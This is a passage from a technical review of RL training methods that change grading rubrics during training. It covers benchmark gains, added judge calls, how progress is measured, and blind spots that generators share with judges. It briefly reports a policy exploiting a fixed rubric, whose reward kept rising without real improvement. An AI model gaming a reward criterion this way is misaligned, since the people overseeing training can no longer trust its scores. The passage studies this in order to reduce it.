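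The schedule mattered more in medicine. On HealthBench, the full method improved the score by 14.6%, rubrics specific to each prompt by 13.5%, the schedule with ordinary scores by 13.4% and a fixed general rubric by 8.3%. *Rubric Curriculum RL* therefore suggests that 13 general criteria can be enough, although Gunjal and colleagues' list of four did badly. But the team derived the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they were well matched to the test. A developer with a new task would first have to find such criteria, a step the paper leaves to future work.

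### How much work the new criteria add

The most immediate objection to these methods is that they add model calls to a process that already takes a lot of compute. The table shows the calls each method adds, based on the papers' settings.

| Method | Criteria to check | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub | Over 30 on average in medicine | Several calls per prompt, before training |
| OnlineRubrics | About 8 more | 9 calls per prompt at each update |
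| RARE | Unchanged | 7.8% more calls during training |
| EvoRubric | Up to 10 stored, plus four new sets | Generating, screening and grading the new sets |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | Grows to 13 in medicine | 28 comparisons per criterion for 8 samples |

RARE provides the best answer to this objection. Its best version made 92,176 calls over three training runs, one for each type of video, which is 7.8% more than the 85,504 needed with fixed rubrics. These figures exclude retries and writing the initial rubrics. The increase is small because RARE generates new criteria only when some existing ones no longer separate the samples, and it rescores all eight answers in one request. A variant that occasionally revises one shared rubric for the whole task added only 0.3% to the calls, but it gained 1.1 points over a fixed shared rubric.

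Rezaei and colleagues don't report the overhead of OnlineRubrics, but we can estimate it from their settings. If grading takes one call for each of the 16 samples, the nine additional calls increase the total number of calls by 56%. Each grading call also has to cover about 18 criteria instead of ten.

EvoRubric does not need an external generator, which cost about $186 per run with GPT-4.1. But if every new set contained the full ten criteria, the judge might have to check more than 50 criteria on each answer, many times the number in the fixed rubric. *EvoRubric* does not report a total for this checking.

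The number of comparisons in Rubric Curriculum RL grows with the square of the number of samples. With eight samples and all 13 criteria active, each prompt takes 364 comparisons, whereas checking each sample against each criterion separately would take 104 verdicts. The judge is only as large as the policy, so each comparison takes little compute. For larger groups, Rubric Curriculum RL suggests a tournament in which each sample is compared with only some of the others.

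### Measuring progress when the reward changes

Changing the rubric makes the training reward hard to interpret. In the RARE example, replacing the length criterion lowered the group's average reward from 0.70 to 0.675, although the answers stayed the same. A developer who saw only this drop might conclude that the policy had become worse.

Such shifts don't affect the update, because GRPO compares samples graded on the same rubric. But the developer needs a fixed measure to decide when to stop or which run is better. All four teams that change the rubric during training evaluate their policies on fixed benchmarks or criteria. EvoRubric also never changes the original rubric, so scores on that rubric remain comparable throughout training.

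*RARE* also tests revisions to its shared rubrics more directly. It continues training from the same saved policy for 20 updates, using either the old or the revised rubric. The revised rubric led to a score 0.79 points higher on the fixed measures. This comparison isolates the effect of the change, but only for one revision of each shared rubric.

A fixed rubric may not measure progress reliably either. In the creative-writing experiments, the reward from a fixed rubric kept rising while the win rate against the untrained policy showed no consistent improvement. Rubric Curriculum RL argues that changing the rubric helps because it leaves the policy less time to exploit any one criterion. As evidence, it reports that its policy kept 93% of its initial entropy, a measure of output variety, while the fixed-rubric policy kept 73%.

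### Shared blind spots

A generator can also miss the same errors as the judge. If every answer in a comparison repeats the false story of the laboratory explosion, OnlineRubrics and RARE have no difference to derive a criterion from. If the answers disagree but the generator treats the false story as true, it may write a criterion that rewards the error, and a judge that makes the same mistake will apply it.

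EvoRubric is particularly exposed to shared mistakes because the same initial model provides both the generator and the screen. Its four sets of criteria also come from one policy, so they can agree because they repeat the same mistake. *EvoRubric* acknowledges that agreement doesn't establish correctness and relies on the screen to remove invalid criteria. In an audit of 20 medical prompts, annotators found that the share of stored criteria that were invalid rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the data to 5.1% at the end of training, compared with 39.1% at the end of training without the screen. The screen agreed with the annotators on only 78.5% of criteria.

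Invalid criteria can harm the policy while only slightly lowering its score on a familiar benchmark. Without the screen, the HealthBench score fell by two points, to 43.1, well above the untrained policy's 34.2. On LLMEval-Med, the score fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained policy's 49.3.

Using several generators helps somewhat. In RubricHub, merging several models' proposals raised the two medical scores by 1.2 and 1.5 points. On two of the legal tasks, Karkehabadi and colleagues combined their candidates with those from a single call and covered 93.4% of the expert criteria, compared with 89.5% and 82.9% separately. Both sets came from the same model, so changing only the search procedure can also uncover missed requirements.

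These gains don't address errors that all the models share. An outside source like the one RLAC uses can be used to check factual claims but not to determine whether medical advice is missing, so someone who knows the subject still has to review at least a sample of the generated criteria.
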